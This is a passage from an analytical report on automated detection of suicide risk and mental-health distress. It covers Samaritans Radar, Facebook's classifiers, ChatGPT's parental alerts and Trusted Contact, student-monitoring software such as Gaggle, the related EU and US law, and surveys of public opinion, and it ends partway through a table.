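The tweets Radar flagged were already public, but a public tweet normally reaches whoever happens to be reading and soon disappears under newer ones. Radar picked out the tweets in which people sounded most distressed and emailed them to anyone who had asked. Making the alerts more accurate would not have solved this problem, because a correct alert is more useful to a bully than a wrong one.

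Samaritans at first defended the app, pointing to the opt-out list and arguing that exemptions in data protection law probably applied because people's vital interests were at stake. It suspended Radar on 7 November and apologised a week later, accepting that it had to "consult even more widely than we have done". It closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted the data.

### Facebook's suicide detection

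Facebook users had been able to report worrying posts for years before the company added software that looks for them. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how the software worked at the time. Classifiers, which are models that sort examples into groups, scored a post's text and comments by how closely they resembled earlier confirmed cases. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" suggested more urgency than "I'm here for you". A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined these scores with the hour and the day of the week. Card says these were included because experts regard the early morning and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts. Joan's post at ten past four would probably have scored higher for its timing, although she was awake because of her job.

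The first versions flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to the reviewers. People write "kill" and "die" in many contexts, and Card gives the example of a student who writes that they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. The engineers had been using all other Facebook posts as examples of harmless writing. They got much better results when they used only posts that other users had reported as suicidal and the company's reviewers had judged harmless, because these included many jokes and exaggerations like the student's.

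This was a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it also trained the software to match the judgments of Facebook's reviewers. Card does not report any check of those judgments against what later happened to the people who wrote the posts. The reviewers' labels are closer to the real question than a post saying "I was diagnosed with depression", but they still don't answer it directly.

When the software flagged a post, a trained employee read it. If the employee thought the writer was at risk, Facebook showed the writer helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, the company could ask local emergency services to make a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe.

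Facebook has published counts of these visits. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported that the software, rather than a user's report, had prompted more than 100 visits in one month. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year, a figure quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US*. Zuckerberg's figure may also cover cases that users reported, which would explain why it is much higher than Card's.

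An outsider can't calculate the software's error rate from the number of visits alone. They would also need to know how many of the people visited were in danger when the police arrived, and how many people in danger the software never flagged. The company's announcements include neither number.

Critics objected to the scale of the scanning as well as to possible mistakes. The software assessed nearly every post in the languages it covered, which in 2018 were English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Neither Rosen nor Card describes asking users for separate consent. Ryan Calo, a law professor whose comments appeared in Gizmodo Australia, worried about what else a company might look for once it had started scanning for suicide risk.

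A police visit is also a much more serious response than a helpline number on a screen. *1.3.1 AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, part of a critical report on technology in mental health, describes a young man in Mumbai whose home the police reportedly visited after a Facebook alert. Indian law gives the police a role in authorising involuntary psychiatric treatment. The same text notes that Facebook consulted experts and people who had survived a suicide attempt, but that few details of the consultation are available.

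Facebook left the European Union out from the start. According to Fortune (2017), Rosen attributed this to "sensitivities" that he declined to discuss. VICE News reported that European privacy rules would have required Facebook to get express consent from each of its 250 million users there. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still uses the technology. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes it as available "in many countries" and also covers Instagram. In 2021 the company updated Card's article to warn that its details may be out of date, so outsiders know less about the present system than about the 2018 one.

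### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, a text message and a phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent.

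The alerts leave out the full conversation. Bitdefender, a security company, points out that teenagers can see the link to a parent's account and can end it at any time, which also ends the alerts. This gives teenagers more say than Radar or Facebook gave anyone, but those who most want to hide something can unlink their accounts or never link them.

Calo's worry about scope also applies to this system, which began with alerts about self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added a notice for parents when it deactivates a linked account over threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026), and in August it announced alerts about eating disorders. A family that linked its accounts in 2025 therefore agreed to a narrower system than the one it has now, though each addition is easy to defend and parents may well want all of them. OpenAI also said in its original announcement that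 it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

The only detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. The institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says it keeps full editorial control.

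The institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, posed as teenagers and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a set of 450 prompts on these subjects led to two alerts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), Fowler, who works with the institute, counts four alerts across all the testing. All four involved accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

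OpenAI disputed the findings. It said that linking two accounts can take several hours, because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and that much of the testing therefore took place before the alerts were active. It has committed to notifying parents within an hour once the alerts are active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert.

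The delay may explain much of the result, since "several hours" could easily be more than three. The two alerts for 251 prompts also can't be read as a detection rate of 0.8%, because a prompt can deserve a helpline number without justifying a message to a parent, and nobody would expect a separate alert for each message in a conversation. The lack of alerts on new accounts is harder to dismiss, but the sample was small. If alerts had been active on 13 accounts, each with the same independent chance of producing one, a true alert rate of up to about 21% would still be compatible with seeing none.

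The most informative finding is that alerts are linked to an account's history. If the software waits for a pattern to build up over weeks, one dark joke will not trigger an alert, but neither will a teenager's first mention of suicide. Parents would then be wrong to assume that alerts respond to the seriousness of a single conversation.

The alerts also depend on ChatGPT treating the user as a teenager. Over a week, Fowler's colleagues sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They gave hints such as middle-school homework and later said plainly that the user was 13. OpenAI's age estimation never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

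The testers wrote only messages meant to cause concern, so they could measure missed cases but not how often the software would flag a teenager who was writing a sad story or complaining about homework.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began to offer a similar feature to adults in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the steps:

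1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. Nothing happens if they decline or don't reply.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If it flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may hear about it, and suggests ways of starting a conversation with that person.
4. Trained reviewers look at the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
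5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app, without any of the chat.

The user can remove the contact at any time. OpenAI promises not to send a conversation for human review without first warning the user, whereas Radar gave no warning. People who see the warning once might avoid the subject afterwards, as Radar's critics feared people would on Twitter. Nobody has yet published evidence on whether this happens.

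The sample notice names the person, states that they discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", and adds that the system may have misread the conversation. It doesn't call the person depressed or ill, which makes it harder to mistake the notice for a diagnosis. Leaving out the chat protects the user's privacy but makes the notice hard to judge. If Joan had been working out the plot of a crime novel, her sister would get the same message as if Joan were in danger, and could find out which was true only by asking her.

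OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to have a calm, private conversation and ask direct questions, and cites research showing that asking people about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts. It also advises calling the emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. A notice can therefore still lead to a police visit, but someone who knows the person decides whether to call.

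The feature works only on personal accounts, so Joan could name her sister with no risk of a notice reaching the depot through a company account. Several outside experts supported the launch, including Munmun De Choudhury, the lead author of the 2013 Twitter study, who sits on OpenAI's advisory council on well-being.

### How many of the alerts would be right?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week.

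With the estimate as a base rate, the formula for positive predictive value gives a rough idea of how the automated step would perform. Suppose the software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 would have such conversations and the software would flag 1,350 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people:

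positive predictive value = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About seven in eight flags would be wrong before human review. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts that useful detection means tolerating some false positives.

The real system probably doesn't use this setting. If one in every hundred of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had a Trusted Contact, the software would flag about 113,000 people a week, or 16,000 a day. A small team could not review each of those conversations within an hour. OpenAI must be using either a much more specific model or a stricter threshold, which would miss more people. The missed alerts in the teenage accounts are consistent with a stricter threshold but don't prove it.

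The base rate is uncertain too. OpenAI's figure comes from its own detection methods, which make mistakes, and it counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, some of whom may not be in danger. People who name a contact may be more likely than the average user to need one, which would make more of the flags correct.

OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of alerts it has sent, or what share of them reviewers rejected or turned out to be false alarms. The company does publish a score of 91% for a version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, but this measures how often ChatGPT's replies met the company's standards, not how often the software correctly identified people at risk.

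### Have alerts saved lives?

The best argument for alerts is that some people who write about suicide want somebody to notice, and time matters when they are in danger. Rosen wrote that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as other reports. The software also found some live videos that users might never have reported.

Meta states that its wellness checks "have saved lives", and with thousands of visits this is probably true. For example, in a video that Facebook produced, a sheriff and a deputy in Chautauqua County, New York, describe a woman who had threatened suicide in a post. Officers traced her by her mobile phone and took her to hospital.

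But the company has not published a number of lives saved or explained how it would count them. Judging whether the alert made the difference in Chautauqua County requires knowing what would have happened without it. A friend might have called the police, or the woman might not have acted on the threat. Doctors face the same problem with preventive treatments, and they solve it by comparing people who received the treatment with similar people who did not. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published such a comparison. The speed of a referral is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the referral helped.

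The case for Trusted Contact relies on more general evidence. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, cites consistent findings that social connection protects people in distress. These findings support encouraging people to talk to a friend, but they don't show that an automated notice helps as much as a friend who noticed unprompted.

How much evidence an alert needs depends partly on who receives it. A false alarm sent to a friend the person chose leads to an awkward phone call, while one that brings the police may frighten the person badly or put them in hospital against their will. On the present evidence, opt-in alerts to a friend are therefore easier to justify than wellness checks on people who never agreed to the scanning.

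Failing to send alerts also carries risks for a company. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of mental health lawsuits about ChatGPT into one proceeding. Fowler counts at least a dozen suits alleging that the chatbot fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. Such lawsuits give companies a strong reason to build alerts, but much less reason to publish how often the alerts are wrong.

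### European law on inferring mental health

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, forbids organisations from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. It is hard to say whether a guess about someone's health, based on their ordinary writing, counts as health data.

SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* (2016), by the ethicist Heike Felzmann and the lawyer Rónán Kennedy, argued before the GDPR took effect that ordinary personal data become sensitive once someone processes them in a way that allows even a preliminary conclusion about a person's mental health. The EU's Court of Justice later took a similarly broad view. In 2022 it held that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the special protection for sensitive data. In 2024 it held that a customer's online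 order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even when the medicine is only probably for that customer. On that reasoning, Joan's score of 0.62 would almost certainly be health data, however unreliable it is.

An organisation would need one of the exceptions to produce the score. The clearest is explicit consent, which an adult who sets up a Trusted Contact comes much closer to giving than someone whose posts Radar searched.

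Another exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public. Felzmann and Kennedy accept that someone who regularly posts about hating their job has chosen to reveal something about their state of mind. They find it much harder to say this of signs that people don't know they are revealing, such as the timing of posts, which Facebook's software used, or the choice of photo filter.

The law also has an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, which Samaritans invoked under the older rules. Under the GDPR, it applies to health data only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover an ambulance crew treating someone unconscious, but it is a poor basis for monitoring millions of people who could be asked for consent. Felzmann and Kennedy also distinguish wanting to help from needing to act.

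The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when another organisation relies heavily on it. An employer who bought depression scores and acted on them might fall under the same rule. Facebook and OpenAI reduce this risk by having an employee review a case before they alert anyone outside the company.

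Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably does not cover text, because the act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of moving. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published the same month, exclude the analysis of written text on the basis of this definition. But the ban would cover software that inferred emotions from the rhythm of someone's typing.

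If Joan's depot were in the EU, the ban would not stop it from scanning the words of her posts for signs of sadness, though it could not analyse how she types. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so a judge could read it more widely. It is also unclear whether depression, which is a disorder, counts as an emotion. The GDPR would be a bigger legal problem for the depot, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely enough for their consent to be valid.

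EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes that include diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease, and medical devices need evidence of safety and performance. Dan Muriello, an engineer on Facebook's team, said in 2018 that "we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis", and the company repeated the point in a 2021 update. This is a fair description of an alert about suicide risk, but it also helps keep such software outside the rules that would require its maker to show how often it is wrong.

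### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general law like the GDPR to cover the scores that HIPAA leaves out, but some states have begun to regulate them. Washington's My Health My Data Act, from 2023, protects health information that a company infers from other data, including with algorithms or machine learning. A company generally needs consent to collect this information unless the information is necessary for a service the consumer asked for.

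Illinois has gone furthest in restricting AI diagnosis, with a law that took effect in August 2025. The law reserves therapy for licensed professionals and defines therapy to include services that diagnose a person's mental health. It also forbids those professionals to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental states. A therapist in Illinois therefore could not run a client's messages through a model that predicts depression, even as a first step. The law applies to therapy, so it doesn't prevent a general chatbot from looking for signs of suicide risk. Also in 2025, Nevada banned companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care.

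New York and California, by contrast, require some chatbots to detect suicide risk. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship, to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar referrals. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which may or may not include general assistants like ChatGPT.

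Both laws require companies to send the message to the user. Neither makes them tell a parent, a friend or the police, so the alerts OpenAI sends to other people go beyond what the laws require. From July 2027, companies under the California law must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many went to people who were in no danger.

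## Monitoring of students' writing in US schools

Many American schools pay a company to scan what students write and alert staff when something suggests danger. One such company, Gaggle, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an article from an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. The title is a question that a student typed into a search engine. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) cites one survey in which 88% of teachers said their school monitored students' activity in some way, and another in which 42% said the monitoring continued off campus.

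The software scans for bullying, violence and nudity as well as suicide and self-harm. Only the suicide and self-harm alerts involve a mental health prediction, but schools and reporters usually count all the alerts together.

### How a sentence becomes an alert

The company Gaggle scans what students write and search for on school laptops 24 hours a day, and on their own computers whenever they are logged in to a school account. A machine-learning model flags possible signs of problems such as self-harm and sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee. If the employee thinks the problem may be serious, the company alerts the school, by telephone when the danger seems immediate. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

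A competitor, Lightspeed Alert, can flag text that a student never sends. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that two students at a Florida school typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed flagged it, and another student said "they were taken away like five minutes later".

If Joan had written her four-in-the-morning post at 15, in a document on a school laptop, the model might have flagged "I don't know why I bother". A reviewer who had never met her would then have decided from a screenshot whether to alert the school. An alert would have given staff her name and her words, whereas OpenAI's notice to a trusted contact leaves out what the user wrote.

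O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, searched government purchasing records and a directory of education technology for companies that sell software for monitoring students online. They found 14 companies and read their websites between February and June 2024.

| What the company's website describes | Companies, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of school-issued devices | 13 |
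| Monitoring at any hour and in any place | 12 |
| AI that flags students' activity | 10 |
| Alerts to school staff after hours | 10 |
| Human review of the software's flags | 6 |
| Monitoring of some activity on students' own computers or phones | 5 |
| A "wellness" or "risk" score for each student | 4 |
| Contacting the police when the company thinks it necessary | 2 |

O'Daffer and colleagues probably undercount the companies that use human reviewers. They list Gaggle as having none, but Bryan and Lurye describe Gaggle employees checking screenshots. O'Daffer and colleagues warn that the company websites they studied are marketing tools and may leave things out or present products too favorably.

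The four companies that score students come closest to making the kind of prediction that gave Joan a score of 0.62. Their risk scores describe the student, whereas an alert concerns something the student wrote on a particular day. Administrators can view the scores by student, class or school. A low score might reassure a teacher who would otherwise have asked a worried-looking student how things were going.

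Students who have only a school laptop are more exposed to monitoring than those with their own computer. For example, a teenager whose family can't afford a computer may keep a diary on the school's device.

### Counts from four school districts

Companies don't disclose their rates of false alerts, so outsiders know them only where a school has kept its own count. Reporters obtained these counts from school records, public meetings and officials.

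| School district | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | They led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | Many were serious and many were false alarms, but there is no count |
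| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |

In Lawrence, one student told Lurye that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Ernala and colleagues' follower model made the same mistake when it treated "mental" and "health" as signs of schizophrenia. Staff also called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. The software had already deleted the files from the students' accounts, but students who had kept copies showed that the flags were wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

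Dangerous messages, like the conditions discussed earlier, are rare, so even good software would produce many false alarms. Suppose that students in a district write two million messages, documents and searches in a year, and that 400 of them deserve attention. Software that found all 400 and wrongly flagged only one in 2,500 of the others would produce about 800 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong, as in Lawrence. Human reviewers can remove some of these errors, but the Lawrence figure covers alerts that reached the school, presumably after Gaggle's employees had reviewed them.

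School officials decided which alerts were non-issues, and nobody checked their judgments against what later happened to the students. Some of the alerts they dismissed may have been early signs of trouble. They judged the remaining third worth following up, which requires less evidence than a diagnosis.

In Vancouver, the writing that triggered alerts ranged from suicide threats to a student's essay about the importance of consent. Staff called one student, Bryn Foster, to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. At Foster's school, which specialises in the arts, about one student in four had triggered an alert, compared with one in ten across the district. Creative writing may explain part of the difference, since young people who write stories and poems write more about death, violence and despair. Real distress may also be more common at the school, and the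 number of alerts doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

### What the counts leave out

None of the districts has published a figure for missed cases. To estimate one, a district would have to check whether the software had flagged students before they attempted suicide or came to harm. The software can be expected to miss some cases, because students who know about it may leave fewer signs for it to find. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a way around it once they know about it. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

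The false alarm rate for suicide alerts alone is also unknown. If 28% of Lawrence's 1,200 alerts concerned suicide, the same share as in Owasso, that would be about 340 alerts. The 800 or so non-issues could include all of these or none of them, because the other 860 alerts could account for every non-issue. The rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Police and involuntary hospitalization

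In August 2023 police arrested a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee over a message she had sent to friends through a chat linked to her school email. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and Gaggle flagged her reply, an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not talk to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

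Her message was misread as a threat, but nobody had estimated whether she was ill, so this was not a mental health prediction. A state law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the adults had used the message as a chance to teach her. EFF, a digital rights organisation, describes a similar case in Arizona, where monitoring software exposed jokes that a student had typed at home in a draft email and then deleted.

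Suicide alerts can also reach the police. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts using Beacon, a monitoring product from GoGuardian, often rely on local police to check on students after hours. A message that a counsellor might handle during the school day could therefore bring an officer to the student's home at night.

Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others, even against the person's will. In Polk County, nearly 500 alerts led to 72 hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts, but this is probably not the rate for all the alerts Gaggle sends. Polk's safety programme received about 125 alerts a year in a district of more than 100,000 students, while Vancouver had 2,200 of its roughly 22,000 students flagged in one year. The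 Polk officers may have received only the alerts that staff or Gaggle considered most serious.

In each of the 72 cases, somebody decided that a child might be in danger, which is stronger evidence than the software's flag. But the figures don't include what the evaluations found or how the students did afterwards, so the cases can't be counted as either successes or errors. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging, not as help. A student who had been in danger might still think the examination was worth it, but one whose poem a reviewer misread would have gone through it unnecessarily.

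### Accurate alerts that exposed students

Reporters investigating the monitoring software Gaggle asked the Vancouver school district for records of what the software had flagged. The district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive documents with the students' names still on them. Students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders in poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots. Gaggle had stored a screenshot for each alert, and anyone with the link could open it without a password.

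Vancouver apologised, and Gaggle changed its system so that links work without a login for only 72 hours. The company keeps that window because staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. A forwarded email can still expose a student during those hours.

At least six of the students in these documents had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender, and staff may have learned this from the screenshots. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Another Durham student wrote something private for an assignment after a teacher promised confidentiality. The teacher did not know the school was trying out Gaggle, which alerted officials to the writing. In 2023, Durham's board voted to stop using the software, although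 most staff in its surveys had found it helpful.

As with Samaritans Radar, better accuracy would not have solved the problem. The self-harm alert in Durham may have been correct.

Students and parents seldom choose this monitoring. District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, reports that schools enrol students automatically and leave families to opt out. Some families cannot opt out. Zoe Reiland's father learned about Gaggle only when he asked whether she could bring her own laptop to school, and the district refused. Surveys have found that students have mixed views of monitoring.

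### Do the alerts prevent suicide?

Schools defend the software mainly by citing cases in which it worked. The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) describes an alert about a student in Seguin who was having suicidal thoughts. A crisis team approached the student and told the parents where to get help. The superintendent said this would not have been possible without Gaggle. Lawrence officials credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle deliberately, typing messages they knew a staff member would read.

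Defenders also argue that a false alarm does little harm. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, told Bryan and Lurye that an alert gives her a reason to meet a student she might not have met otherwise. Her account fits false alarms that lead to a meeting with her, but not those that lead to police taking a student away. Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored to a playground without fences or supervision, and points out that a school may be liable if it misses a threat on its own devices.

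The research institute RAND found some support for the schools' accounts. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, school staff and health care providers told RAND about students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed. These accounts are better evidence than a count of alerts, because the staff knew which students their other programmes had found. But they rely on people remembering successes, and a student whom every programme missed would be unlikely to come up in an interview.

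RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks overall. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of its authors, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counsellors. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, about as much as one extra counsellor. Software monitors far more students than a counsellor sees, but a counsellor can also help them. No study has compared the two ways of spending the money.

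Bryan and Lurye reported in March 2025 that no independent research showed the software reducing suicide or violence. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* is an attempt to measure an effect on suicide. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changed in places that adopted something with how much it changed elsewhere:

estimated effect = change in counties with Beacon − change in counties without it

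The study compares suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties that used Beacon continuously and 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustments for region and population.

That is a large effect, and the two groups' similar rates before the pandemic make the comparison more credible. But the method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the software, which the pandemic makes hard to assume. Schools that could pay for Beacon year after year may also have hired counsellors or had better local health services. Some control counties may have used Gaggle or another product, which would make Beacon's effect look smaller than it is.

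The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Some of a county's young people have left school or attend schools that don't use Beacon. If Beacon covered half of the county's young people, suicides in that half would have had to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. The study describes its causal inferences as limited.

According to The Pitch, GoGuardian claims that counties using its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates, and that Beacon has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020. The second claim has the same weakness as Meta's claim to have saved lives. The company also credits its software with a fall in student suicides in Neosho, Missouri, from an average of two a year to none. If deaths occur independently and the average rate stays at two a year, the probability of a year without any is e^−2, or about 14%. Several years in a row without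 a suicide would be much less likely to be chance, but a district may buy the software after an unusually bad period, when the numbers would probably have fallen anyway.

### Rules on monitoring in 2026

Federal law leaves most decisions about monitoring to schools. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets schools share identifiable student information with contractors that do the school's work, and the main children's privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, covers only children under 13. The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools.

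Hurkadli and Stewart describe a 2022 Minnesota law that stops schools and technology companies from accessing students' activity on school devices, including their browsing, except to respond to an imminent threat. It is unclear how a school would learn of such a threat without already monitoring students, so the law's effect on suicide monitoring depends on how broadly schools interpret the exception.

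News From The States' *Phones, school-issued laptops and AI* reports on a 2026 Utah bill to make public schools give parents an online portal, starting in July, that shows their children's screen time and the websites they have visited. The *K-12 Leader's Guide to State Screen Time Legislation* by Linewize, one of the 14 monitoring companies, lists the bill as signed. The law gives families more information about what schools record, but it also lets a parent see that a child has been reading about depression or about being gay.

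California updated its privacy law for education technology in September 2026. The new act will also protect students in higher education starting in July 2027, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026).

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Student journalists at Lawrence High School objected to Gaggle in 2024 because it could expose their confidential reporting. Administrators agreed to exempt them, but the students allege that the exemption never took effect. In August 2025 nine current and former students sued the district under the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches.

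When its contract with Gaggle ended that summer, the district switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a school board vote. The change became public when the district's lawyers cited it as a reason to dismiss the case. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected this argument in April 2026 because the district had changed its supplier but not its behaviour. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants and dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, since the district no longer monitors them. The constitutional claims against the district continue.

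Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports the district's defence that the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 permitted the monitoring and "perhaps even required" it. The act requires schools that receive certain federal subsidies to filter the internet and monitor what minors do online. But it also states that it does not require anyone to track the internet use of an identifiable person, which weakens the argument that the district had to do this monitoring. This does not settle whether the act or the Constitution allows so much monitoring.

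The students have already won a dispute about records. When they asked for contracts and messages about the switch, the district took months to respond. In June 2026 Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay the students' attorney fees (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026). She later set the fees at more than $113,000 (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026).

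The district has not adopted a settled policy to replace the software. The school board agreed to create a committee on AI more than two years ago, but disbanded it in October 2026 after four meetings. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district’s AI committee disbanded with no specific policy recommendations* (2026) reports that the committee had no chance to recommend a policy. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself is constitutional. Vratil has scheduled a jury trial for 4 January 2027 and expects it to last eight to ten days.

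## What people say about being labelled or monitored

The Lawrence students went to court to object to monitoring. Researchers have asked other people about it, mostly in interviews and small surveys, and most participants had never knowingly encountered the software they were judging. Their answers show what people fear and what they would agree to, but not how a label would affect them. The closest evidence on that comes from clinics that tell young people they are at high risk of psychosis.

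### Agreeing to be counted or to be found

*Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016) reports on five two-hour focus groups held in the western United States in spring 2015. The 26 participants were Twitter users with an average age of 27, and 16 of them said that a professional had diagnosed them with depression.

Most participants accepted the use of public tweets to estimate how common depression is, if researchers kept the data anonymous and reported only totals. One woman compared it to fluoride in drinking water, which people don't choose but which does more good than harm. Many thought that anyone who tweets in public has in effect consented to analysis. But some believed that old tweets were out of reach because Twitter would not let them scroll back that far, so they misunderstood what they were consenting to.

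People disagreed about software that could identify individuals. A man with depression said that if he sounded irritable, his family asked whether he had taken his medication. A woman with depression thought that a message from an algorithm saying she seemed low would make her feel lower. Others saw an advantage in software that monitors people whose friends aren't paying attention, and one man admitted that he unfollowed people who posted that their lives were terrible.

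The groups responded well to the idea of a therapist following a patient's mood through tweets between appointments, with the patient's explicit consent. Some participants said they were bad at telling a doctor how they had been feeling or for how long.

*Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (Ford, Curlewis and colleagues, 2019) reports what 183 social media users in the UK thought of a proposal to use software to look for signs of depression in Facebook posts. Mental health charities would then advertise their services to the people it picked out. The table shows how many people said yes to each question. People count as having experienced depression if their symptoms had ever made them think about seeking help.

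| Question | Everyone | Had experienced depression | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
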